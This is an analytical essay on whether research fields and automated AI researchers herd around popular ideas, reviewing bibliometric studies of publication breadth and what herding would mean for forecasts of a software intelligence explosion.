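A neglected idea that does well in a fair test still needs other researchers to notice it and take it up. Publication records suggest that this gets harder as a field grows. They also show that computer science has narrowed over the past decade, but the narrowing began before language models were widely used. Studies disagree about whether scientists who use AI work on a narrower range of topics. All these records describe human researchers, some of whom use AI as a tool, so they are only indirect evidence about a field in which AI systems choose the topics.

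### Why large fields entrench their best-known work

*Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) argues that a flood of papers makes it harder for new ideas to catch on, for two reasons. First, readers who can't keep up stop weighing each idea on its merits and instead sort new papers by their relation to famous ones. Researchers respond by presenting their work as an extension of something well known, and a paper that fits nothing familiar is less likely to get published, read or cited. Second, an idea normally spreads gradually, as a few readers build on it and other people build on their work. When too many ideas arrive at once, they compete for the same readers and none spreads far.

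When a field publishes more papers without gaining readers, an idea that would have spread can die out. Suppose 1,000 researchers each read 100 papers a year, and 4% of those who read a certain unusual paper write a paper that builds on it. If the field publishes 2,000 papers a year, each gets 50 readers on average. The unusual paper leads to two more, those lead to four, and the idea spreads. If the field publishes 10,000 papers a year, each gets ten readers on average, so the same paper leads to only 0.4 more and the idea dies out.

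Chu and Evans tested their argument on 90 million papers from 1960 to 2014, in 241 subjects.

| | 1,000 papers a year | 100,000 papers a year |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between one year's ranking of the 50 most-cited papers and the next year's | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| Median time for a successful paper to reach the most-cited 0.1% | 9 years | Under 1 year |
| Share of papers that disrupt earlier work more than they develop it | 49% | 13% |

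*Estimates by Chu and Evans for small and very large fields. The times are for papers published in 1980.*

A paper counts as disruptive if most of the later papers that cite it don't also cite the work it drew on. This measure can fall simply because reference lists get longer, which makes a later paper more likely to cite both the original paper and its sources. The times in the second row are more relevant to neglected ideas. A paper in a small field can gain acceptance over a decade, but in a very large field, the few new papers that become famous do so almost at once. A result as decisive as AlexNet's could still get noticed there, but an approach that improves slowly and gains a few supporters each year would struggle.

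The direction of cause is uncertain. Chu and Evans find an effect of field size beyond the effect of time, but the *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* discusses the possibility that a field first settles on a fruitful set of core papers and then grows because of them. Citing a famous paper is also different from following a fashion. The same 1976 paper has been the most cited in molecular biology every year since 1982, but Chu and Evans concede that few people would call the field stagnant.

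Automated researchers can read far more than people can, so a field full of them might not run short of readers. But they would still have to choose which papers to build on, and language models already tend to favor highly cited ones. People would also remain part of the audience, if only because they allocate much of the funding, and they would have no more time to read than they do now.

### Computer science since 1990

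Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, followed 7.2 million computer-science papers from 1990 to 2025. They took the ten most prominent keywords from each abstract and calculated, for each year, how unequally authors used them. If $x_1 \le x_2 \le \dots \le x_n$ are the numbers of papers that feature each keyword, the Gini coefficient is

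$$G = \frac{2\sum_{i} i\,x_i}{n\sum_{i} x_i} - \frac{n+1}{n}$$

The measure of keyword concentration is 0 when every keyword is equally common and approaches 1 when a few keywords dominate. It stayed at about 0.26 until 2017, the year the transformer appeared, and then rose to 0.33 by 2025. Over the same eight years, AI's share of computer-science papers grew from 40% to more than 55%.

Researchers also moved toward AI. Lu and colleagues assigned each author every year to AI, systems or theory, depending on where most of that year's papers fell, and counted 918,862 moves between subfields. Of these, 53.81% ended in AI, only slightly more than in a stable field, where the share could hardly exceed half because an author must leave AI before entering it again. The total includes about 494,000 moves into AI and at most 424,000 out of it, and someone who alternates between AI and systems papers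 adds to both numbers. Lu and colleagues describe the people most likely to move as mid-career, but the likelihood of moving peaks 31.8 years after first publication, which is late in most careers.

Reviewers also seem less confident, as one would expect if they were overloaded. Their average stated confidence on a five-point scale fell from 3.9 in 2017 to 2.9 in 2025, although the earliest reviews come from a single conference.

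Lu and colleagues conclude that each breakthrough uses up the variety from which the next one would have come. Their evidence for this is weaker because they use nouns as a stand-in for ideas. They count a noun as an idea once it appears in at least ten papers two years in a row, and as dead after three years without that status. New nouns became more common after AlexNet and again after the transformer, then less common. The number of nouns in use also fell below what a fitted growth curve predicted, and the shortfall was larger after the transformer than after AlexNet.

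This method would have missed the revival of neural networks. Words such as "network", "layer" and "weight" were in constant use throughout the kernel era, so the method could never have counted the idea behind them as dead. It could also count a new product name as a new idea.

The same method gives one hopeful result from structural biology. After the arrival of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, the number of nouns in use grew much more strongly than the number of new ones. Lu and colleagues think this is probably because AlphaFold solved protein structures that researchers had long been unable to determine, which reopened nearly dormant lines of work. If so, people with a good AI tool revived old ideas on a large scale because the tool removed a technical obstacle, not because anyone changed their opinion of the ideas.

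They also simulated a rule, now in force at several conferences, that authors who submit more papers must review more. In the simulation, 5 of 100 scientists submit about 20 papers each per round and the rest submit about two. Without the rule, these five provide 5% of the reviewing capacity, before papers are matched to reviewers by topic. Under the strongest version of the rule, they provide about a third, and the accepted papers cluster around their tastes. This clustering is partly built into the model, because its reviewers penalize distance from their own taste 7.5 times as heavily as low quality. Still, a similar rule for automated researchers would give most of the reviewing to whichever systems wrote the most papers.

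### Why the kernel era left no trace

The Gini coefficient can't detect a field's switch from one approach to another. It did not change while most of machine learning was abandoning neural networks, but that isn't evidence that the field stayed diverse.

Suppose a small field has four keywords. In 1990, "network" appears in 40 papers, "kernel" in 10, and two unrelated keywords in 25 each, which gives a Gini coefficient of 0.225. By 2000, "kernel" appears in 40 papers and "network" in 10, while the other two counts are unchanged. The coefficient is still 0.225, because it depends only on the sizes of the groups and not on which keyword each group represents. By this measure the field is as varied as before, even though one fashion has replaced another.

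Machine learning was also a small part of computer science in those years, so even if everyone in it had crowded onto a single method, databases, networking and the rest of the field would have diluted the effect. The count of moves between subfields similarly misses changes of method within a subfield. The AI category includes both neural networks and Gaussian processes, a kind of kernel method, so a researcher who switched from one to the other in 1998 would not be counted as moving.

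Whether the line is flat or rising, it therefore can't show on its own whether ideas are being neglected. Attention should concentrate on transformers if they have the best prospects. Lu and colleagues accept that concentration can be efficient but worry about what remains for later. To find a neglected idea, one would have to count papers on particular methods within machine learning, as Koch and Peterson did for deep learning and its rivals, and then judge whether the unpopular methods deserved more attention.

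### Scientists who use AI as a tool

Growth may narrow what a field studies, and so may AI use. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, published by Hao, Xu and colleagues in *Nature* in 2026, covers 41.3 million papers in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, received nearly five times as many citations and led their first project 1.37 years earlier.

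As a group, however, the AI papers covered less ground. Hao and colleagues turned each paper's title and abstract into an embedding $p_i$. They drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 others from the same discipline, found the center $c$ of each set, and measured its reach as

$$\max_i \lVert p_i - c \rVert$$

the distance from the center to the farthest paper. They repeated this 1,000 times. The median reach of the AI papers was 4.63% smaller, and the gap appeared in all six disciplines.

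This figure comes from comparing two sets of papers of equal size, but Hao and colleagues write that AI adoption "shrinks" the range of topics by this amount, which makes it sound like a change over time. AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total, and adding papers on a narrow range of topics to a field doesn't reduce the range the other papers cover. Science would narrow only if scientists gave up other topics to write the AI papers. Any set of papers that share a tool, such as a particular microscope, might also cover a narrower range of topics than a random set.

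Hao and colleagues found that AI use was concentrated where data were plentiful, while a topic's popularity and funding made almost no difference. Scientists could plausibly abandon questions with little data, since career rewards this large give them a motive to do so. Papers that cited the same AI paper also cited one another 22% less often than in other research, which suggests that many people may have been working on the same problem without building on each other's results.

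The definition of AI is broad. Among the most common methods in the sample are support vector machines (SVMs) and principal component analysis, a standard way of summarizing data that predates the personal computer. A biologist who sorted cells with an SVM in 2005 counts as an AI user. Most of the evidence is therefore about people using conventional machine-learning tools. The sample also excludes computer science and mathematics, where researchers develop the tools, so it provides no direct evidence about fashions within AI research.

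Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas (2026) do include computer science in *When AI Meets Science*. From 227 million works, they identified those that used AI as a research method rather than just mentioning it, and found that these also covered fewer topics than the rest. They relied on abstracts, so they missed many cases. In a sample of papers with full texts, they identified 2.1% as AI-based from the abstracts and 7.6% from the methods sections.

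For individual papers, however, *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) found that research using AI scored higher on two measures of novelty and on citations. Both findings can be true, because a thousand people could each combine AI with their own subject in an unusual way and still write papers that resemble one another. Similarly, the methods of the agents that worked on sycophancy looked original individually, but nearly all followed the same earlier paper.

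### People who write with language models

Studies of language models give a more favorable picture. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* found that researchers who began writing with them posted 36% to 60% more papers, depending on the repository. They also became about 12% more likely to cite books, and the work they cited was on average about four and a half months newer and slightly less well known. A shift toward less-cited work could help overlooked ideas, but a shift toward recent work would hinder the revival of old ones.

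The same study found that more complex prose went with a better chance of publication in papers written without AI, but a worse chance in papers written with it. Polished writing no longer helps reviewers pick out careful work, and the study warns that they may rely more on an author's reputation and institution. Chu and Evans expect overloaded readers to take a similar shortcut, which would hurt an unknown researcher with an unpopular idea.

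*Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) traced the careers of 775,323 scientists, mostly in biomedicine. The average number of fields a scientist published in each year rose from 2.3 in 2022 to 2.8 in 2025, and the share who published in a field new to them rose from 30.4% to 35.5%.

Researchers can each broaden their work while their field narrows. If ten researchers each study a different topic and then all take up the same three, each covers more topics than before but the group covers fewer. Here, papers in the major fields became more evenly spread over topics, and scientists who left their home field scattered more widely, so this narrowing didn't occur. But Zheng and colleagues don't claim that language models caused the change. The scientists whose papers showed the most signs of AI writing already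 worked across more fields before 2023, and the gap between them and the others then widened.

### Whole fields over the past decade

Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, asked whether entire disciplines changed course after 2022. They used the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. For each discipline and year they drew random pairs of papers and compared the technical terms in each. If $P$ and $Q$ are the frequencies of terms in two papers and $M$ is their average, the distance between the papers is

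$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_t P_t \log_2 \frac{P_t}{M_t} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_t Q_t \log_2 \frac{Q_t}{M_t}}$$

which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for papers with no terms in common. Random pairs are nearly always close to 1, so small changes in the average matter.

The average hardly changed in physics and mathematics. In computer science it fell by 0.016 over the decade, at a nearly steady rate. The decline was already under way in 2015 and slowed after 2021, from about 0.0019 a year to 0.0013. If people's use of language models were the main cause, the decline should have sped up.

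Most of the decline in health and life sciences came from standard phrases about licenses, ethics approval and author roles, which journals increasingly require. The decline had steepened after 2022, which seemed to confirm the fears about AI, but it largely disappeared when Bekkerman and colleagues removed 105 such terms. They made no similar correction for computer science, where the name of the NeurIPS conference rose from 107th to 15th among the most common terms. Much of that increase probably comes from reference lists. Papers that cite the same conference are likely to have related topics, but part of the field's measured decline may reflect bibliographies more than research.

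The study has only three years of data after 2022, so it can't rule out an effect that appears slowly. The slight slowdown in computer science is also uncertain, because some of the alternative tests showed no significant change.

### How the results fit together

| Study | Papers or people | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | 7.2 million computer-science papers | Across years, 1990–2025 | Narrower after 2017 |
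| Hao and colleagues | 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences | AI papers against others | AI papers cover less ground |
| Castro-Torres and colleagues | 227 million works in 46 fields | AI papers against others | AI papers on fewer topics |
| Zheng and colleagues | 775,323 scientists, mostly biomedical | Across years, and by signs of AI writing | Broader after 2022 |
| Bekkerman and colleagues | 2.5 million papers in five disciplines | Across years, 2015–2025 | Computer science narrower, physics and mathematics flat |

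*Main results on the breadth of research.*

Most of the apparent conflict comes from the second and third columns. AI papers can form a tight cluster within physics while physics as a whole stays just as varied, especially when they are a small share of all physics papers. Both studies that follow computer science over time found that it narrowed. They differ on whether the narrowing began with a break in 2017, but Bekkerman and colleagues have only two years of data from before then, too few to establish an earlier trend.

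The growth of AI as a subject could account for much of the narrowing in computer science without any change in how AI researchers choose ideas. If AI's share of papers rises from 40% to 55%, the chance that two random papers are both about AI rises from 16% to 30%. Two AI papers share more vocabulary than an AI paper and a database paper, so the average distance between papers falls even if work within AI is as varied as before. The field-wide figures therefore can't show whether work within AI has become less varied.

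Growth in output has not widened the range of topics studied in computer science or narrowed it in physics or mathematics. Scientists' use of language models has had no clear effect on breadth so far, though in biomedicine it coincided with an increase. This counts against a strong form of the prediction that AI tools amplify research fashion. But it is poor evidence about autonomous researchers, because a scientist who uses a chatbot to write up a zebrafish experiment has already chosen the topic.

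### When AI-written papers become training data

Another worry is that AI systems could favor popular ideas more with each generation. If they write papers that lean toward those ideas, and companies train new models on those papers, the new models could lean further in the same direction. Each generation would then learn from a narrower literature than the last.

Suppose that 10% of a field's papers concern an unpopular method. AI writes a share $w$ of the next round of papers, people write the rest, and people keep devoting 10% of their papers to the method. If $s_t$ is the method's share of the literature in round $t$, then

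$$s_{t+1} = (1-w)\cdot 10\% + w\,f(s_t)$$

where $f$ is the share that a model produces after training on a literature with share $s_t$. Take $f$ to be the effect of a temperature of 0.6, which turns 10% into 2.5%, and assume that each model trains only on the latest round.

| Share of papers by AI | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 8.5% | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| 90% | 10% | 3.3% | 1.3% | 1.1% |
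| 100% | 10% | 2.5% | 0.2% | 0.004% |

*The unpopular method's share of the literature in the invented example.*

When people write most of the papers, the loop does little damage. Even when AI writes 90% of them, the people writing the rest keep the method at about 1% of the literature. It disappears only if nobody outside the loop writes about it, or if people start taking their ideas from the models. Real training data also include older papers, which would slow the decline.

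There is good evidence for the first step, that AI-written text is entering the literature. Zheng and colleagues estimate from the wording of biomedical papers that the average AI-written fraction rose from 0.05 in 2021 to 0.19 in 2025. Their method gives roughly 0.05 even for text from before ChatGPT, so the real increase is about 0.14. Bekkerman and colleagues found that 20 words that language models use unusually often more than doubled in frequency between 2015 and 2025, in both the abstracts and the bodies of papers.

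These are changes in wording, but the loop requires changes in ideas. If a person chooses the topic and a model only rewrites the sentences, $w$ is close to zero in the example, however many papers show signs of AI use. Bekkerman and colleagues found no matching drop in the variety of vocabulary within papers. The word "delve", one of the best-known signs, was rare before 2023, peaked in 2024 and fell sharply in 2025, probably because companies updated their models and authors learned to avoid it. Neither study examines what happens when later models are trained on these papers, so neither tests whether those models propose a narrower range of research.

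Autonomous researchers would make $w$ a real quantity, since they would supply ideas as well as words. But the loop could then also favor neglected ideas. A model trained before October 2026 learned from a literature that treated the Exponential Time Hypothesis as almost certainly true, and a model trained on later papers will learn that it is false. Similarly, if a laboratory assigns a thousand agents to an unpopular method and publishes what they find, including the failures, the next generation of models will have much more material on that method than human interest alone would have produced.

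## What this implies for forecasts of automated progress

Forecasters of automated AI progress usually assume a huge rise in research labor and calculate how much faster AI would then improve. They give little attention to which ideas the automated researchers would explore. This omission matters most if labor can replace experiment compute, because a moderate increase in duplicated work could then determine whether progress keeps accelerating. If compute is the limit, progress is unlikely to keep accelerating anyway, and exploring more varied ideas would mainly make better use of the available compute.

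The disputed outcome is a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve the software behind AI, the improved systems do more and better research, and progress keeps speeding up without more chips. Forecasters judge its likelihood with two formulas, one for how labor and compute combine and one for how quickly ideas get harder to find.

### When labor can replace compute

Let $L$ be research labor, whether human or automated, and $K$ experiment compute. If the two inputs have equal weight, the effective research effort is

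$$F = \left(\tfrac{1}{2} K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + \tfrac{1}{2} L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily compute and research labor can replace each other. If $\sigma$ is above 1, they are substitutes, so a laboratory short of compute can compensate by adding researchers who plan each experiment more carefully. If $\sigma$ is below 1, they are complements, and extra researchers soon add little without more compute.

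If labor rises a hundredfold and compute stays fixed, research effort at $\sigma = 2$ grows by a factor of $(\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 10)^2$, or about 30. At $\sigma = 0.5$, it grows by a factor of $1/(\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 0.01)$, or just under 2.

| $\sigma$ | Labor up 100-fold | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | Unlimited |
| 1 | 10 | Unlimited |
| 0.83 | 6 | 32 |
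| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Close to 0 | 1 | 1 |

*Research effort as a multiple of its starting level, with compute fixed and equal weights.*

The row for 0.83 corresponds to a case in Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, where even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. A compute bottleneck could therefore rule out endless acceleration and still allow decades of progress at today's pace in a year or two.

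### Two estimates with opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated $\sigma$ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If labor and compute are good substitutes, a company should switch heavily to compute when compute gets cheap relative to salaries. With $w$ for the cost of labor and $p$ for the price of compute, the formula above implies

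$$\ln\frac{K}{L} = \text{constant} + \sigma \ln\frac{w}{p}$$

so $\sigma$ is the slope of a line through the data. Across 27 yearly observations, the slope was 2.58. With equal weights, that would turn a hundredfold rise in labor into about 35 times the research effort.

Whitfill and Wu then tried a version in which research needs experiments close in size to the largest current models. The second input is the number of such experiments a company can run, which is its research compute divided by the compute for a frontier training run. The estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value makes no economic sense, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and at zero, extra labor achieves nothing.

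The two versions give different results because compute became cheaper while near-frontier experiments became more expensive. If the price of compute halves and frontier training runs grow eightfold, an experiment at that scale costs four times as much. Companies spent a growing share of their money on compute throughout. This looks like a response to falling prices when measured in raw compute, but when measured in large experiments, companies seem to have kept paying for something they couldn't do without, even as its price rose faster than salaries.

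Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. Under that assumption, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes in the data, and they concede that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first estimate is less stable than they suggest. It drops to 1.49 when they use only the years from 2020 on, and to 0.89 when they calculate compute prices differently. The lower value would make labor and compute weak complements, yet they describe all these results as qualitatively similar. Adding training compute to the equation also changed the answer substantially, which counts against the first version because the addition should have made no difference if raw compute were the right measure.

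### Which version fits the kernel era?

The version with large experiments fits the evidence better. The best plain network of 2010 would have needed about ten years of computing on a 1990s processor, and no number of extra researchers with ordinary machines could have run it. More recently, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* (Josephson) reports that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and validate. The transformer, for example, brings large gains when training compute is high and relatively small ones when it is low, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026).

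The 2003 convolutional network is a good counterexample, because its designers replaced a lot of computation with a better idea. The history therefore suggests that no single $\sigma$ describes a whole field. Whitfill and Wu tie the necessary size of an experiment to the largest current model, but in 2000 it depended on the idea being tested. Researchers could show that a new kernel worked with a few thousand examples, but they couldn't do the same for a large neural network. Labor was therefore a good substitute for compute in kernel research and a poor one in neural network research.

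Because of that difference, automation could hurt neglected ideas. A manager with a million agents and few spare chips would sensibly assign the agents to ideas that need little compute to test. Labor would then seem to replace compute quite well across the laboratory, but only because the laboratory had stopped trying ideas that need large experiments. A laboratory that did this in 2000 would have dropped neural networks. One forecaster who worked on the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures timelines and takeoff model* (2025) expects such a shift toward labor-heavy research to speed up progress, though the model leaves it out.

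Better extrapolation would be a healthier way around the bottleneck. If researchers can predict full-size results from tests a thousandth of the size, the same compute can run a thousand times as many useful experiments. Whitfill and Wu show that a fixed ability of this kind doesn't change whether an explosion is possible. An ability that kept improving might, and automated researchers could get better at fitting trends to small tests. More efficient algorithms alone wouldn't help in this version, because they reduce the compute needed for research experiments and frontier training runs in the same proportion.

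### Returns to research effort

The other formula leaves compute out and asks whether a growing workforce can outpace the growing difficulty of research. Let $A$ be the quality of AI software, for instance how efficiently it uses computing power. Then

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

apart from a constant. The exponent $\beta$ describes how much harder improvements become to find as software gets better. The exponent $\lambda$ describes how well researchers work in parallel. If $\lambda = 1$, doubling the workforce doubles the speed of progress. If $\lambda = 0.7$, it raises the speed by only 62%, because some of the newcomers repeat what others are doing. Economists call this the "stepping on toes" effect.

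Once AI does all the research, better software means more or better researchers, so $L$ grows in proportion to $A$. The growth rate of $A$ is then proportional to $A^{\lambda - \beta}$, which rises over time only if $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$. Forecasters usually express this as a ratio:

$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} > 1$$

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates $r$ from the growth of software efficiency and the number of published papers in three areas of AI. Its central estimates range from about 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% intervals are wide, at 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning and 1.07 to 3.21 for language models.

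Chan and colleagues averaged the three areas, which gives $\lambda = 1.40$ and $\beta = 1.01$. They calculated that, with these values, each doubling of software quality would take 76% as long as the one before. If doubling initially took 4.5 months, progress would be ten times faster than today after about a year and a half.

The inputs to this calculation are rough. Paper counts miss ideas from elsewhere, such as the residual connections in language models, which draw heavily on work in computer vision. Software and compute also grew together, so some of the gains credited to researchers may be due to larger computers. When Ho and Whitfill used OpenAI's staff and compute instead of paper counts, $r$ came out at just under 1.

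Compute matters even more in forecasts than in estimates of past progress. If labor and compute combine with $\sigma = 1$, and compute accounts for two-thirds of the effect, then adding labor alone has only a third of the full effect. Ho and Whitfill point out that this cuts every estimate to a third. The range becomes 0.40 to 0.63, well short of what an explosion would require. If $\sigma$ is below 1, the condition for an explosion is stricter, because improvements would have to get easier to find over time, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

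### How herding would change the estimates

Herding would affect the forecast by lowering $\lambda$. If crowding among automated researchers cut $\lambda$ by 30%, the range from 1.2 to 1.9 would become 0.84 to 1.33, which includes the explosion threshold of 1. Preventing an explosion takes a 17% cut in $\lambda$ at the bottom of the original range and a 47% cut at the top.

Smaller cuts also greatly affect timing. The table applies them to the average values from Chan and colleagues and keeps the first doubling at 4.5 months.

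| Cut in $\lambda$ | $r$ | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 1.4 years |
| 10% | 1.25 | 2.1 years |
| 20% | 1.11 | 4.6 years |
| 30% | 0.97 | Never |

Nobody has measured the size of the cut in $\lambda$, and 30% is only an illustration. A cut of that size means that the wasted share of work grows with the workforce. For example, if 100 agents do as much useful work as 25 independent ones, then 10,000 agents would do as much as about 630, so a hundredfold increase in agents would bring only a 25-fold increase in useful work. If instead 30% of all work repeated other work however many agents there were, progress would be slower but $r$ would stay the same.

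The experiments on parallel agents make this kind of waste plausible, but agents working in the same direction don't necessarily duplicate one another's work. The methods that Anthropic's agents developed for sycophancy were nearly all alike, and the scores still improved. Crowding may instead use up the good ideas in a popular direction faster, which would appear in this formula as a higher $\beta$. A 43% rise in $\beta$ has the same effect on $r$ as a 30% cut in $\lambda$.

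The historical estimates also come from fields where human researchers were already herding, so forecasts should adjust only for how much more or less automated researchers would herd. If laboratories spread their agents over more directions than human researchers cover, and $\lambda$ rises by 10%, the range becomes 1.32 to 2.09.

A more basic difficulty is that the average fitted $\lambda$ is 1.40. Taken literally, this means doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, as if they helped one another instead of slowing one another down. Whitfill and Wu assume that $\lambda$ can't exceed 1, and so does Tadepalli (2026) in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. The fitted value probably also includes the effects of borrowed ideas and growing compute, so it can't be used to measure how much work people duplicated in the past.

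By Tadepalli's own estimate, even less herding would be enough to prevent an explosion. In his model, an explosion requires AI to get more efficient at the research tasks it can already do and to take over the remaining tasks fast enough. He estimates a return of 1.07 on efficiency, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52, and a return of 3.45 on taking over tasks. Both must exceed 1, and they did in 49% of his simulations, though he warns against reading that figure as a probability. Since both returns are proportional to $\lambda$, a 7% cut in $\lambda$ would bring the efficiency return below 1, while the return on taking over tasks would stay far above it.

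This matters for the yes-or-no question only if compute isn't the bottleneck. With Ho and Whitfill's compute correction, the range is already 0.40 to 0.63. Herding would reduce it to between 0.28 and 0.44, which would slow progress but not change the conclusion.

### Limits on parallel work

Even a lower $\lambda$ implies that a large enough workforce could achieve any speed of progress. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) argues that this is implausible. No number of engineers can double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because some steps have to wait for others. The paper proposes that effective research effort is limited by either labor and other inputs or the "parallelization technology" that divides up the work and combines the results, whichever is scarcer.

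An explosion then depends on how fast this technology improves:

- If it keeps up with the growth in research inputs, the usual conclusions hold.
- If it falls behind the inputs but still improves faster than the technology that the research produces, an explosion still happens, only more slowly.
- If it improves just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

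Trammell says parallel work depends partly on the ability to make nonredundant plans and spread out over promising directions. Instructions that keep agents from all choosing the same method would therefore help raise the ceiling on parallel work. He thinks copies of current AI systems are much less diverse than a human team of the same size, and considers this a severe limitation. But he expects investment in fine-tuning and continual learning to eventually make AI teams more diverse than human teams, because networks are easier to modify than brains.

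### One-time gains and lasting gains

If automated researchers recover many neglected ideas, progress might speed up permanently or only while they work through the backlog.

In a field whose software doubles in efficiency every year, agents might find two extra doublings among neglected ideas in their first year. The field would then stay two years ahead of its old trend but move no faster than before. If wider exploration instead raised the pace to 1.25 doublings a year, the field would need eight years to gain the same lead. The backlog of neglected ideas therefore matters more than a change in pace for a three-year forecast, but less for a twenty-year one.

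*Does AI speed up research?* describes a model of the backlog by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In the model, an agent is like a robot that picks every apple up to a certain height, including some that people had missed, and leaves the rest. Returns fall sharply once the low apples are gone. As of March 2026, agents seemed able to find improvements to leading algorithms worth about a week of professional work. A more capable agent can reach higher apples, so a series of better agents could look like steady progress even if each one soon runs out of improvements to find.

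The mathematical results OpenAI released in October 2026 seem to come partly from working through a backlog of problems that people had built up over decades. Running the same models again on the problems still unsolved would probably produce far fewer solutions per attempt. After that, the pace would depend on better models and on how fast people or AI systems come up with new problems worth solving.

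A one-time gain can still have lasting effects by enlarging the workforce. Under the average values from Chan and colleagues, two extra doublings of software quality would raise the pace of later progress by 72%. If $\lambda$ were 30% lower, the same two doublings would reduce the pace by 4%, because improvements would get harder to find slightly faster than the workforce grew.

This calculation assumes that every improvement makes later ones harder to find to the same degree, which is probably wrong for neglected ideas. A direction that few people have explored may have many easy improvements left, as deep networks did for years after 2012. One such idea could be worth more than a hundred small ones, because it lowers $\beta$ for a while instead of just raising $A$. Whether automation produces a burst of progress or a lasting rise may therefore depend less on how many neglected ideas agents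 recover than on whether any of them opens up a new area.

### Three explanations of the delay and their forecasts

Suppose automated researchers had removed 90% of any delay caused by lack of attention during the kernel era, but had left the computers as they were. How much this would have shortened the 15-year wait depends on how much of the wait came from lack of attention.

| Cause of the 15-year wait | Wait with automated researchers | Speedup |
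|---|---|---|
| Lack of attention | 1.5 years | 10-fold |
| Slow computers | 15 years | None |
| Slow computers for ten years, then lack of attention for five | 10.5 years | 1.4-fold |

**If lack of attention caused the whole delay**, labor was the scarce input and $\sigma$ was high. This case is the most favorable for an explosion, but it is also where herding does the most damage. A large workforce that shared the field's preference for kernels would barely have shortened the delay. A forecaster who accepts this explanation should know how varied the agents' choices are before predicting a tenfold speedup.

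**If slow computers caused the delay**, the next big change of method will come when chips are fast enough for it, regardless of which ideas automated researchers favor, so the forecast should follow the growth of compute. In Thomas Kwa's forecast, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029. At that rate, a test that needs a hundred times the compute available today becomes feasible in just under five years. Automated researchers would refine existing methods in the meantime, and it would hardly matter if they all refined the same one.

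If the causes came one after the other, as the running times of the 2010 networks suggest, automation would shorten only the last part of the wait. There would be an early burst as agents test untried ideas that recent hardware has made practical. After that, new methods would arrive about as fast as growing compute makes them practical. In this example, even agents with perfect judgment could not have shortened the wait by more than a factor of 1.5, because hardware accounted for ten years of it.

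The explanation that combines inattention with limited compute fits the evidence best, though it relies on one rough estimate for one kind of problem. Inattention could also matter more in the future. It accounted for five years, or a third, of the wait in the kernel era. If compute brought new ideas within reach every two years, the same five-year lag would make up most of the delay, and removing it would speed up progress much more.

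### What the forecasts include

None of the main recent forecasts has a separate term for the variety of ideas that researchers explore.

| Forecast | Experiment compute | Research taste | Variety of ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Included | Included, on a single scale | No separate term |
| METR | Included | Left out as a separate skill | Only through diminishing returns to labor |
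| Chan and colleagues | Discussed, but left out of the calculation | No separate term | Only through $\lambda$ |
| Tadepalli | Left out | No separate term | Only through $\lambda$ |

Chan and colleagues name duplicated effort as one reason extra researchers bring diminishing returns, and they include new paradigms among the software advances that AI could produce. But their formula adds every kind of advance to the same quantity, $A$, so a new paradigm differs from a better setting for an old method only in how much it adds. Tadepalli objects to formulas in which enough first-year students could replace an outstanding researcher, and he proposes separating the tasks that AI can do from those it can't. Even with that change, the formulas would not account for whether the AI agents all hold the same views.

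In the AI Futures Project's model, better research taste is the main cause of an explosion in AI progress. AI systems first take over coding, which speeds up experiments until compute runs short. After that, most of the acceleration comes from choosing better experiments and learning more from each one. In 38% of simulations, improvements in taste alone are enough to keep progress accelerating. In the median case they aren't, and each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the last. The project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) moved its forecasts slightly earlier.

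The order of events in this model matches what researchers expected a few years ago. Owen (2024) interviewed eight researchers for *Automation of AI R&D*, and they thought AI would take over coding and debugging well before it could choose research directions. AI systems have since become very good at choosing experiments for a given problem, so the ability to choose directions may not lag far behind. The project's estimate of how fast taste improves predates that evidence and is based on how quickly AI moved through the range of human ability on other measures.

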